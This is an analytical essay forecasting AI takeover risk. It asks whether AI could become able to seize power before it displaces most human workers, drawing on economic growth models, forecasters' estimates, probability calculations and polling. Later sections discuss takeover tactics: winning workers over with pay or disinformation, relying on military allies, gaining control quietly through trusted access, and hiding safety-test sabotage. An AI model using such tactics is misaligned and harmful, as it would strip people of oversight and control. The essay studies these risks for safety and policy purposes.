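The 30% figure is a guess, and a lot depends on which tasks it covers. An AI that did all the world's bookkeeping, customer service and translation might reach 30% without being good at strategy or weapons research. But the reply holds if even one combination among a very large number of tasks is dangerous. It is also consistent with a window for takeover, because if realized displacement means half of people's work, a point of no return at 30% would come first.

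Christiano has told Kokotajlo that AI products will take far less time to develop than earlier products did. Companies could then deploy each generation of AI, and it could affect the economy, in the months or years before a much better one arrived. In the notation above, this reply implies that g is small. The argument is stronger for software that can be updated overnight than for anything that needs a new factory.

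### Europe's conquests as a precedent

Kokotajlo uses the European conquest of much of the world as a historical example. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. The Industrial Revolution began around 1760, and world growth really picked up only around 1850. Kokotajlo concludes that other societies had passed something like a point of no return before there was anything unusual in world output.

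Kokotajlo says that most of the conquest preceded the acceleration in growth, and figures from the historian Philip Hoffman's *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* partly support this. Europe has about 8% of the world's land, according to Caltech's *Why Did Western Europe Dominate the Globe?*, but Europeans held 35% of the globe by 1800, when industrialization had barely begun in Britain and hadn't reached the rest of Europe. By 1914 they controlled 84%. More than half of that territory therefore came after 1800, when Europeans increasingly had steam-powered gunboats and repeating rifles. Kokotajlo's claim is doubtful if we measure conquest by area, but the narrower claim that a great deal of conquest came first is safe.

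A reader of the essay's other version, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, objects that growth was already fast by 1700. The United Kingdom's population grew by 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500, 0.39% from 1500 to 1700, and 0.76% from 1700 to 1820. Even 0.14% was high by earlier standards. A population growing at that rate doubles every 500 years and would grow about 4,000-fold in 6,000 years, far more than the world's population did between 5000 BC and AD 1000.

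Kokotajlo replied that an observer would not have recognized a new era until around 1700, after the point of no return, but accepted that the precedent was weaker support than it had seemed. The reader offered a modern equivalent in which American output doubles in 15 years and then again in seven, and people don't agree that something has changed until the end. On this reading, growth and conquest accelerated together, but this took time to become obvious in the statistics.

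The conquests may be better evidence for Kokotajlo's point about different skills, because they suggest that a society can be far ahead in fighting before it is far ahead in production. In 900, western Europe was poorer and less advanced than the Middle East or southern China. Over the following centuries it became very good at a kind of war that relied on firearms, armed ships, new fortifications and disciplined troops. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca Empire with 167 men and defeated an imperial bodyguard of 5,000 to 6,000.

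Europeans also had centuries to practice on each other, starting in the late Middle Ages. An AI planning its first takeover would have no such experience, unless it could gain some from simulations or from the work people gave it.

### How fast AI improves and how fast it changes the world

The researcher Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes two speeds that people often confuse in forecasts about output. Capabilities takeoff is how quickly AI's abilities improve as they approach and pass human level. Impact takeoff is how quickly AI goes from significantly affecting the world to transforming it.

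AI's impact could grow faster or more slowly than its capabilities. If AI became extremely capable within a few years but regulations, safety concerns and other obstacles took decades to overcome, its impact would grow much more slowly. But more advanced AI might also be quicker to deploy, in which case its impact could catch up quickly. Davidson's extreme example is a world where regulation prevents almost any economic effect until misaligned AI suddenly seizes power. This is essentially Yudkowsky's prediction, and in Davidson's terms it combines a steady rise in capabilities with the most abrupt impact possible.

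Davidson measures AI's capabilities by the share of mental tasks it could readily automate, weighting each task by how much people earned doing it in 2020. A task counts as readily automatable if automating it would be profitable and a firm that prioritized the work could finish the necessary engineering and reorganization within a year. Davidson expects AI to go from 20% of these tasks to all of them in about three years, and to become significantly superhuman within another year, according to *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, another of Alexander's summaries.

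We can't infer from those three years when people will lose their jobs, because most firms never make automation their priority. Davidson's economic forecasts leave out various possible delays in adoption. Physical limits could also hold back output. In Davidson's growth model, unlimited mental labor with the same machines, buildings and technology would raise output only about fourfold, because mental labor can't fully replace physical inputs.

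Davidson calls economic figures lagging indicators because they may change only long after AI has acquired dangerous abilities. They are still useful for measuring change in the economy. One of Davidson's measures is how long world growth takes to rise from 5% to 20% a year. Another compares how long successive doublings of the economy take. Davidson's historical table gives 223 years for the doubling that ended in 1820, then 83, then 33, so the second and third each took between a third and a half as long as the one before. None of the five doublings since 1913 was at least twice as fast as the previous one.

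Christiano's slow takeoff allows a doubling to be up to four times as fast as the one before it. A fourfold speedup would be larger than any in Davidson's table, though Davidson notes that AI Impacts, a research group, found a plausible case of an even larger one around the agricultural revolution. Davidson's best guess is that a couple of doublings will each be three or four times as fast as the one before, with a more than 20% chance that one will be over eight times as fast.

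### Whether AI automates research or ordinary work first

The window is longest in scenarios like *AI 2027*, where AI takes over AI research inside a few companies while everyone else works as usual. In 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued against this order in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*.

They first argue that AI companies looking for revenue should aim at ordinary work rather than research. American labor productivity grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022, and they attribute only about 0.4 percentage points of this, or a fifth, to research and development. Much of the rest came from more and better equipment, improved management and learning on the job. American employers also spend about 20 times as much on labor in general as on research labor.

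They add that research is harder to automate than it looks. They listed 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for six of them. Only one of those six was among the five most important tasks, which also included handling toxic materials safely and preparing tissue samples. An AI that could do the whole job would need to use equipment, manage long projects and work with colleagues, and by then it could do most other jobs too.

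Lastly, Erdil and Barnett doubt that AI could improve itself very far without help from the rest of the economy. AI researchers need computers to run experiments, and if ideas and experiments can't easily replace each other, a million more automated researchers would soon be waiting for computer time. Economists measure how easily more of one input makes up for less of another with the elasticity of substitution. One estimate for labor and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7. Erdil and Barnett calculate that if the same figure held for ideas and experiments, self-improvement in software would run out before making AI ten times as efficient. Further progress would need more chips, and speeding up chip production would mean using AI throughout the chip industry and its suppliers. They admit that the evidence is poor and that AI research could be an exception.

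They therefore expect several highly visible waves of automation and large-scale job losses before AI causes explosive growth or scientific progress. If they are right, people will lose jobs and political attitudes will change well before anything like *AI 2027* could happen.

The argument about money is weaker when applied to takeover. A company may automate its own research because doing so helps it beat its rivals, even if society would gain more from automated accountants. Medical science is also an awkward comparison for AI research, because an AI researcher doesn't prepare tissue samples and can do nearly the whole job at a computer.

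Their order of events also depends on firms adopting AI fairly soon after it can do the work. If adoption took ten years, most office workers would still have jobs when AI research no longer needed people, even if AI had learned office work a few years earlier. The limit on computing power is their best argument against a long window, because it applies directly to AI research and doesn't depend on whether office workers lose their jobs.

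### Learning inside a data center

AI may also depend on the wider economy for practice. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research won't quickly produce an AI that is superhuman at everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. An AI that improved itself in isolation might keep raising its test scores and still fail at real-world tasks.

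Reed observes that AI has become good at what it has been able to practice. Programmers put an enormous amount of their actual work online as code, but for most other jobs the internet has only descriptions and advice. Reed points out that there is no equivalent of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for raising money for a start-up, fighting with knives or negotiating with Yemen's Houthi movement. Learning these skills from text would be like learning chess from commentary without seeing any games. More efficient learning wouldn't help much if the relevant data didn't exist.

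AI companies could try to simulate the missing experience, but an AI can't easily check whether its simulation is accurate. Even in programming, automatic graders can be too generous. Reed cites a finding that software project maintainers would reject almost half of the AI solutions that passed automatic grading on SWE-bench, a coding test. Markets and politics are harder to simulate accurately because the result depends on how millions of people respond, which nobody knows in advance. Reed compares the isolated AI to a board-game player who spends weeks perfecting a strategy and finds it useless a few minutes into the game.

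A reader of the essay replies that skills might generalize suddenly once an AI had enough training, and that companies could collect the data they needed from a few industries where AI is easy to deploy. Reed concedes that AI companies could build their own factories and record the workers, or take over one industry at a time, but thinks this would be slow and expensive.

If Reed is right, an AI that has never operated outside the data center is less likely to take over, particularly if its plan relies on building new weapons or predicting how governments will react. The argument applies less strongly to an AI that relies on hacking, which it could practice on copies of real software. An AI that advised executives and officials every day, like Agent-5 in *AI 2027*, would get the practice Reed thinks it needs.

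Reed's argument also ties AI progress to deployment, which can happen without displacement. A lawyer who corrects an AI's draft contract teaches it what a good contract looks like while keeping their job. If AI companies can learn from such corrections, AI might gain years of experience in most professions while people still work in them. Reed gives a good reason to expect superhuman AI to arrive later, but not necessarily to expect a shorter window for takeover.

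### Growth and productivity up to late 2026

World output was growing at roughly 3% a year in late 2026, about as fast as before ChatGPT. American labor productivity has grown at roughly 2% to 3% a year in the mid-2020s, somewhat above the 1.9% average that Erdil and Barnett give for 1988 to 2022. But it also grew unusually fast around 2000, long before generative AI, so an extra percentage point for a few years wouldn't be clear evidence of AI's effect. General-purpose technologies can also hold productivity down at first, while firms pay to reorganize around them.

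Normal growth in 2026 fits Christiano's prediction almost as well as Yudkowsky's. AI revenue of $100 billion a year, used as a rough measure of AI output, is a little under 0.1% of world output, which is over $110 trillion. If AI output tripled every year from there, it would add about 0.2 percentage points to world growth in the first year, 0.5 in the second, 1.6 in the third and almost 5 in the fourth. Revenue probably understates what AI produces, which would make these increases come sooner, but a world heading for Christiano's slow takeoff in the early 2030s could easily have had normal growth in 2026.

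AI revenue may indicate whether takeover or economic change will come first sooner than economic growth does. A commenter, evidently Christiano, considers a slow takeoff very likely if AI revenue reaches tens of trillions of dollars before AI transforms the economy, and is much less certain if it reaches only tens or hundreds of billions. If revenue started at $100 billion and tripled every year, it would reach $10 trillion in a little over four years.

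Some of what Yudkowsky and Christiano said in 2021 is now easier to judge, and so far each looks right about the part he emphasized. Christiano expected a series of mediocre coding assistants, each slightly better than the last, to speed up programming a great deal before any catastrophe. Coding assistants have improved more or less as he described, and by May 2026 Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code. Christiano also imagined a boom in which hundreds of billions of dollars were spent on automated AI research, and Yudkowsky replied that bureaucracy would keep it from adding much to economic output. Total investment in AI has reached hundreds of billions of dollars a year, though most of it isn't for automating research, and world economic growth has barely changed.

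Yudkowsky and Christiano also bet on how soon AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Yudkowsky thought an early win slightly more likely than Christiano did, and in July 2025 AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores. This suggests that AI's abilities can improve faster than Christiano expected, but it has little bearing on how fast the economy adopts AI.

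Erdil and Barnett's prediction has been only partly tested. AI has changed programming far more than most other work, so its effects look less evenly spread than they expected. But AI research still involves people, and Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration in October 2026 even with parts of the work automated. Erdil and Barnett would expect that result if computing power or the remaining human tasks were holding research back. Reed can cite the trouble AI models had designing experiments when Epoch tried to automate its own work. A lack of practice could explain this, but so could several other weaknesses.

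Nobody has yet seen an AI capable of causing a point of no return, so growth figures can't be used to test what would happen at one. A few years of AI-driven growth at 7% or 20%, with people still able to switch the AI off, would be good evidence for Christiano, so Alexander slightly overstates the problem when he remarks that the two forecasts look the same until you are dead. If an AI company found that its research no longer needed people while the world economy was still growing at 3%, Erdil and Barnett would have been wrong about the order, and the window for takeover could already be open.

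## How long the window could last

Two intervals determine the length of the window. One is the adoption lag, measured here to the date when AI does half of people's work. The other, the takeover delay, runs from the date when AI can do most paid work to the date when it could carry out a sudden takeover. The difference between them is the length of the window:

window = adoption lag − takeover delay

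If the result is negative, AI displaces workers before it could take over, and there is no window.

Suppose AI can do most paid work by 2030 and actually does half of people's work by 2040. If it becomes able to take over in 2034, the window lasts six years, from 2034 to 2040. If firms needed only three years to adopt it, AI would do half the work by 2033, a year before it could take over, and the window would never open. AI might also become able to take over before it could do most ordinary jobs, because it might learn to hack, design weapons or manipulate officials first. If that happened in 2028 and adoption still took ten years from 2030, the window would last 12 years.

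The length of the window depends only on the intervals between events. If every kind of AI progress came twenty years later, the window would be just as long, so people who disagree about when human-level AI will arrive may still agree about how long the window would last.

### How much work people still do

New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the last users adopt them. The simplest such curve is the logistic curve. If AI does half of the displaceable work ten years after it becomes able to, its share after *t* years is

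share = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − 10)))

where *k* sets how steep the curve is. If AI's share takes ten years to rise from 10% to 90%, *k* is about 0.44.

On this curve, AI does about 1% of the displaceable work at the start of the adoption lag, 7% after four years, 21% after seven, half after ten and 90% after fifteen. In the example with a six-year window, takeover therefore becomes possible when AI does only about 7% of the work. That is close to the roughly 8% of jobs that AI has automated in *AI 2027* shortly before people lose control. AI's share averages about 24% over the six years.

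A steeper curve with the same midpoint leaves more people at work when the window opens. At year four, AI would do 0.5% of the work if the rise from 10% to 90% took five years, and 21% if it took twenty. Real adoption would be less smooth than any of these curves, especially if a recession caused many firms to cut staff at once.

The window's length also depends heavily on the choice of half as the threshold. On the original curve, AI does a quarter of the work after 7.5 years, so a window that ended there would last 3.5 years instead of six. A window that ended when AI did 90% of the work would last eleven years.

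### Scott Alexander's estimates

Few people have published estimates of both intervals, but Scott Alexander did in *My AI Opinions* (June 2026). He measures each from the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that could do 90% of knowledge work jobs.

| Time from AGI until | 25% chance of less than | 50% chance of less than | 75% chance of less than |
|---|---|---|---|
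| AI does half of knowledge work jobs | 3 years | 10 years | not given |
| AI is smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| The point of no return | 3 years | 10 years | 50 years |

The first row is the diffusion gap, and Alexander calls the second the superhuman gap. He doesn't estimate when AI could carry out a takeover, so the second and third rows serve as approximations.

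He bases his median for the diffusion gap on the personal computer. In *My AI Opinions*, he estimates that PCs took about twenty years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs. AI has so far spread faster than the PC by nearly every measure he considers, such as the growth of AI companies' revenue, so he halves the figure, though he admits that this estimate is naive. He attributes almost all of the chance of a gap longer than ten years to regulation, but notes that regulation has delayed even Waymo's driverless taxis by only about five years. AI could prove effective in jobs that need no government approval, and he expects this evidence to help it get approved for others.

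For the superhuman gap, he argues that AI went from worse than a child to expert level in a few years in many fields, and that the distance from expert to genius is smaller. In chess and Go, AI went from beating some professionals to beating everyone in only a few years. Those games are unusually favorable cases, because few other fields let an AI practice against itself. Alexander also points out that there is less training data from above the human level than from within it, and that an AI that is brilliant at most of a subject might still make idiotic mistakes in the rest.

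His figures for the point of no return are the least certain. He calls them "just a hand-wavey attempt to multiply some of the others." That point could come early if AI became superhumanly persuasive, because an AI that could talk people out of stopping it might not need wide adoption or superhuman ability in other fields. If AI had to spread through the economy before it could become superintelligent, the point of no return could come late.

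### The odds that AI gets there before it spreads

Alexander's medians imply that superhuman AI will probably arrive before human-level AI has finished spreading, but he doesn't say how likely this is. The probabilities below are a new calculation from his published figures and depend on assumptions he didn't make.

The calculation treats each gap as log-normal, meaning the logarithm of its length follows a bell curve. This is a natural choice for a time that can't be negative and might be very long. Each curve is centered on the logarithm of the median, which is 10 years for diffusion and 4 years for superhuman AI. The spread for the superhuman gap, 1.71, comes from the distance between the quartiles. Alexander gives no upper quartile for diffusion, so its spread of 1.79 comes from the lower quartile and the median alone.

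If the two gaps are independent, the difference between their logarithms also follows a bell curve. Its center is ln 10 − ln 4 = 0.92, and its standard deviation is √(1.79² + 1.71²) = 2.47. Superhuman AI arrives first when the difference is positive. The center is 0.92 / 2.47 = 0.37 standard deviations above zero, so the probability that superhuman AI arrives first is about 64%.

The two gaps are probably correlated, because some of the same things would shorten or lengthen both. If the correlation between their logarithms is 0.5, the spread of the difference falls to 1.75 and the probability rises to about 70%. This is because a shared cause that doubles both gaps doesn't change which one ends first, so the order depends more on the difference between the medians.

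By the same method, the point of no return is about equally likely to come before or after AI does half of knowledge work, because both medians are ten years. This result doesn't depend on the correlation, but it does depend on the medians, as the following table shows. Each changed row keeps all other assumptions the same.

| Assumption about the diffusion gap | Superhuman AI first, independent | Superhuman AI first, correlation 0.5 | Point of no return first, independent | Point of no return first, correlation 0.5 |
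|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median 10 years, as Alexander estimates | 64% | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| Median 5 years | 54% | 55% | 40% | 36% |
| Median 20 years | 74% | 82% | 60% | 64% |
| Median 10 years, upper quartile 20 years | 66% | 72% | 50% | 50% |

Halving the superhuman gap would have the same effect on the first two columns as doubling the diffusion gap. The missing upper quartile, which the log-normal curve puts at about 33 years, matters much less. Changing it to 20 years shifts the result by only two percentage points.

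The order of the milestones is easier to estimate than the length of the window. On Alexander's figures, if the gaps are independent, there is about a 47% chance that superhuman AI arrives at least five years before AI does half of knowledge work, and about a 38% chance that the point of no return comes at least five years before it. On these figures, a window of several years and no window at all are both quite likely.

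### What these odds leave out

The log-normal curves fit Alexander's figures only roughly. The fitted curve for superhuman AI has quartiles of about 1.3 and 12.6 years, compared with his 1 and 10. The curve for the point of no return has quartiles of about 2.4 and 41 years, compared with his 3 and 50. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates.

Alexander gives no upper quartile for diffusion because he thinks other changes would have made the idea obsolete by then. If superintelligent AI had already rebuilt the economy, or eliminated the people in it, asking when offices adopted a human-level model would make little sense. A log-normal curve doesn't account for this and gives diffusion gaps of 50 or 100 years a substantial probability. Such cases hardly affect whether takeover or job displacement comes first, but they would make an average window length meaningless.

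His diffusion gap also ends well before AI does half of all work. If knowledge work made up 40% of jobs, half of it would be only 20% of jobs, and most plumbers, nurses and builders would still be employed. A window that lasted until AI did half of all work would therefore be longer than these figures suggest, especially if robots took many more years to become cheap and reliable.

The point of no return is a more serious problem, because Alexander's definition includes futures in which AI is too entrenched in the economy to remove, even if it couldn't win a sudden attack. In those futures, adoption causes the point of no return, which can therefore hardly come long before adoption. Counting only the futures where AI could seize control directly would push the date later and make the odds worse than even.

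However, Alexander's standard is the ability to eliminate humanity, and an AI might be able to seize a government and keep people working for it well before that. For that reason, the even odds may understate the chance that a takeover becomes possible first. It isn't clear which effect is larger, so 50% is best treated as a rough midpoint.

### How recursive self-improvement changes both intervals

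Recursive self-improvement could shorten both the takeover delay and the adoption lag. Alexander calls its speed one of the biggest blank spots in his forecasts, because nobody knows how fast research would go if there were far more AI talent than computing power to test ideas.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) assumes that once AI does all the coding at an AI company, most further progress comes from "research taste," the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. Better taste produces better AI, which has better taste, but good ideas also become harder to find. If taste improves fast enough, each doubling of AI's abilities takes less time than the last. Suppose the first doubling takes a year. If each later one takes 20% less time than the one before, ten doublings take about 4.5 years. If each takes 20% more, ten doublings take about 26 years. In the model's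 simulations, the rise from fully automated research to superintelligence sometimes takes months, and sometimes much longer because progress stalls until more computers are available.

Fast self-improvement lengthens the window if it affects only research. In the earlier example with a ten-year adoption lag, cutting the takeover delay from four years to one extends the window from six years to nine. If self-improvement halves both the lag and the delay, the window shrinks to three years. If it cuts the lag to four years but the delay only to three, the window shrinks to one year.

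The length of the window also depends on when adoption speeds up. Suppose AI becomes able to take over after four years, when adoption would take another six, and then doubles the speed of adoption. The window then lasts three years instead of six. AI that is already capable of takeover can shorten the window this way but can't prevent it, because the window has already opened. Only weaker AI could prevent it, by speeding up adoption beforehand.

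Alexander thinks that once AI is superintelligent, its ability to organize its own adoption outweighs the obstacles. This seems right for software and paperwork, but replacing workers also takes enough computers. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes AI that can perform a task from AI that could replace everyone who does it. An AI able to do half of all mental tasks would displace almost nobody if there were only enough chips to run one copy. A takeover might need far fewer copies than mass displacement does. Self-improvement could reduce the computing power each copy needs, but as long as chips are scarce, it will probably shorten the takeover delay more than the adoption lag.

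### Other estimates of how fast AI passes human level

The AI Futures Project expects a faster rise than Alexander does. In December 2025 the forecaster Eli Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year of AI that could replace an AI company's entire coding staff, and a 60% chance within three years. The project's model gave 26% and 43%, and Lifland raised these figures mainly because the model left out automated chip production and the automation of the wider economy.

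Lifland's interval probably begins earlier than Alexander's, since AI is likely to master coding before it can do 90% of knowledge work. It also ends later, because the AI Futures Project's superintelligence has to exceed the best humans at virtually every mental task by twice as much as they exceed the median professional. A log-normal curve through Lifland's two figures has a median of about two years. If Lifland's interval and Alexander's diffusion gap are independent, combining them gives a roughly 75% chance that superintelligence arrives before AI does half of knowledge work. This estimate mixes two people's forecasts, so it shows only what would follow if both were right.

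The group's next major revision to the model made very fast rises less likely. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, took into account that developers have to train a new model before they can benefit from better methods. It also suggests that, with automated chip production, AI would be quite unlikely to take more than five years to go from automated coding to matching top experts at virtually everything. That interval ends at about the time AI can do most knowledge work, so it comes mostly before the takeover delay and is only indirect evidence about it. The forecasts also assume that companies go as fast as technically possible. A deliberate slowdown in AI development would lengthen the takeover delay.

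In November, the group moved its forecast dates much earlier. METR, a research organization that measures AI's abilities, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused around 80% of the speedup. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI was speeding up AI progress to about 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of so large an effect by November below 4%. They now expect AI that can do all AI research without people to arrive in 2027, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. They also cite a simple model by Davidson that predicts superintelligence in about a year if AI can keep improving its own software without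 extra chips.

These dates would bring the start of the adoption lag much closer without changing its length. Alexander made his estimates five months before the METR report. If he now cut his median estimate of the superhuman gap from four years to two, the chance that superhuman AI arrives before wide adoption would rise from 64% to 74%, or from 70% to 82% with the correlation included.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that the METR report is evidence only about the automation of AI research. Faster research at Anthropic doesn't bear on Reed's argument that AI would still need practice in the outside world to master other work. Tadepalli also suspects that more computing power for experiments explains some of the speedup.

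If Tadepalli is right, AI that can do most jobs will arrive later. The window could then be very long if a takeover relied mainly on hacking, as in the twelve-year example, but short if it required skills that AI could learn only in the outside world.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030 but thinks current models can't automate white-collar work because they lack basic learning abilities. If self-improvement supplied those abilities, AI might go from unable to do most jobs to superintelligent very quickly, which would make the takeover delay short. The window would then last almost as long as the adoption lag, unless superintelligence shortened that lag too.

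### Forecasts of takeover itself

Paul Christiano has recently given some of the few published estimates that come close to dating takeover capability. He thinks there is a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, unless AI companies slow down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports his estimate of the risk that a takeover actually happens. If both figures refer to roughly the same year and a takeover would require such an AI, his estimates imply about a 30% chance that it would take over if it existed.

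Christiano had joined OpenAI's board shortly before but was speaking as a private citizen. His forecast is striking because in 2018 he made the best-known case that the economy would change first. If AI could overthrow a government by late 2027, people would almost certainly still be doing nearly all the work, so the window would open while AI adoption was still very low.

Others are less confident that this will happen so soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and considers it possible but unlikely that humanity will pass the point of no return that year. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance of AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.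 The futures in which superhuman AI arrives by 2029 are probably also those in which automation comes well before 2040, so his forecasts don't imply an eleven-year window.

### Other estimates of the adoption lag

Estimates of the adoption lag vary even more. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence on high-stakes decisions, quoted in the AI Futures Project's reply to them, suggests a lag of decades. If AI became capable of takeover four years after it became able to replace workers, a thirty-year lag across the whole economy would give a 26-year window. But most office work would probably change sooner.

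*AI 2027* describes a much shorter window of one to two years, between the loss of control at the end of 2027 and the automation of most of the economy around 2029. Adoption is fast in this scenario because superintelligent AI organizes it.

Past forecasts give some reason to expect a longer window than the estimates imply. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened and found that most forecasters had underestimated how fast AI's abilities would improve. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in predicting world events, were among the furthest off. If forecasters are making the same mistake about the rise from human-level to superhuman AI, the takeover delay will be shorter than they expect, and the window will be longer by the same amount unless they have also overestimated the adoption lag.

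## What it means for safety that people still run the economy

If the window lasts several years, people will still be running the power stations, ports and chip factories that AI depends on during that time. An AI that seized control would need them to keep working, and they could refuse. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors on the gradual disempowerment paper, described the value of this leverage in a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed."

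However, Mowshowitz points out in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that dictators have repeatedly taken physical control of countries while depending on the population to produce and fight. They had to keep people alive and risked a revolt if they went too far, but they still ruled. An AI that depended on human workers could rule in the same way.

### Whether workers could stop a takeover

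Workers would matter most if an AI company couldn't or wouldn't switch off its own model, since otherwise the company could do so before any strike took effect. The workers would have to know that something was wrong, act together, and hold out against lies and threats.

Knowing that something is wrong may be the hardest part. A technician at a power station can see how much electricity a data center uses, but not whether its AI is designing drugs or plotting a coup. The evidence would be inside the AI company, so everyone else would depend on someone there finding it and making it public. Suppose a researcher posts records that appear to show a model sabotaging its own safety tests, and the company replies that they show a harmless bug. The technician would have to decide whom to believe, perhaps after asking an AI. Public distrust of the industry could make people more likely to believe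 the researcher. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But people who distrust a company may still be far from willing to cut off its power on a stranger's word.

Acting together would be difficult even if workers agreed about the danger. Most of those still at work during the window have little direct leverage over the AI, since a strike by teachers, accountants or shop assistants would hurt other people and leave it running. The workers with leverage are those who maintain data centers, run the grid, or make chips and spare parts. If a data center employs 200 technicians but could run with 60 for a few months, at least 141 would have to walk out to shut it down, and the owner could hire replacements or move the AI to another site. Chipmakers could stop deliveries, but the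 AI would still have the chips it was running on and might not need new ones for years. Grid operators could act much faster, because a few people in a control room can disconnect a large customer, and a data center's backup generators usually have fuel for a few days at most.

Duvenaud argues that governments can tolerate civil disobedience today because most people have jobs and can't spend every day blocking roads. He thinks that if 30% or 40% of people had nothing else to do, a state would have to restrict protest or collapse. During the window, people would therefore have more power to strike than later, but less time to organize and a less obvious reason to.

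The AI could also try to win workers over by offering higher pay or persuading them that the accusations came from a foreign rival. It would only have to convince enough of them to keep the machines running. Threats would be harder to carry out while people still did most of the work, because human police and soldiers could refuse orders. Dictators have the same problem, which they overcome partly because each soldier expects the others to obey. An AI with allies at the top of an existing army could rely on that expectation without building its own force.

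Refusing to work is a weak defense against an AI that gains control quietly through advice and trusted access, because nobody would know when to refuse. It should work better against an open seizure of power, or after a failed attempt has alerted people to the danger. An AI that expected workers to refuse might also delay its attempt until robots could replace them, although nobody knows whether an AI able to take over would prefer to wait.

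### Alarm before the job losses

Low displacement could make people complacent. Someone who loses a job to AI has a reason to want it regulated. If most people keep their jobs until after a takeover becomes possible, pressure for regulation might come too late.

Most Americans were worried about the pace of AI by September 2026, when it had displaced at most a few percent of white-collar workers. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a survey from that month in which 64% of adults, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, thought AI was developing too fast, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a similar figure of 63% in February, though Pew also let people answer "not sure."

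People can fear for their jobs long before they lose them. In a March Quinnipiac University poll, seven in ten respondents thought AI would reduce the number of jobs. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an interview with Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota. Theusch still drives for a living but can picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night.

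Many worries about AI also have nothing to do with jobs. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* cites a Politico poll in which 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% named blackouts, and 21% named job losses.

Takeover worries people too, but less than some poll figures suggest. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But when asked which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Fear of extinction is also becoming more partisan. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals with this concern has risen from 42% to 61% since 2023, while the share of conservatives has barely changed, from 45% to 44%. If only one party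 takes up the issue, laws to prevent takeover may pass only when that party is in power. For now, the parties' voters agree on the aim. Ortutay and Sanders report that about eight in ten adults consider it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and AP-NORC found similar shares among Democrats and Republicans.

AI became a campaign issue in the 2026 midterm elections. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counts 136 races for Congress or governor with advertising about holding technology companies to account. It counts only two ads that mentioned Big Tech from Democrats and their allies between 2020 and 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against the industry and wants Democrats to keep using this message, so its claim that the message wins elections deserves some skepticism. Still, the increase is too large to dismiss. Most of the ads were about the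 cost of living or corruption, and only some warned of dangers from AI itself.

It is harder to tell how much AI affected the results. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. But *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) concludes that AI doesn't seem to have decided people's votes except in certain local races and ballot measures. Hashim is probably right, since people can call an issue a major factor even when they would have voted the same way without it. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans backed by the AI industry's campaign groups lost their races. That is weak evidence of AI's effect, because Republicans of all kinds lost heavily that year.

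Voters had a more direct effect on data centers. Gage counts 41 local ballot measures about them, 40 of which went against the industry. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data center capacity. People who were mainly worried about their electricity bills may therefore slow AI development and delay when takeover becomes possible. They may also slow adoption, since replacing millions of workers takes a lot of chips, so the window could become longer or shorter.

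People in the United States are clearly alarmed about AI even though it has displaced few workers. But their alarm may produce laws about electricity, jobs and misuse that do little about a misaligned model inside an AI company. Some popular proposals would be more useful. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Separately, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. But it's easy to agree with a pollster, and President Trump has resisted a slowdown because it might give China an advantage. AP-NORC found that 39% of adults trusted neither party to do a good job on AI.

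### Warning shots

A frightening accident could turn this general concern into urgent action. Alexander defines a warning shot as an AI disaster or near-disaster that makes people as afraid about AI safety as they were about terrorism after September 11 or COVID in March 2020. In *My AI Opinions*, he gives a 50% chance of one before AI crosses the point of no return.

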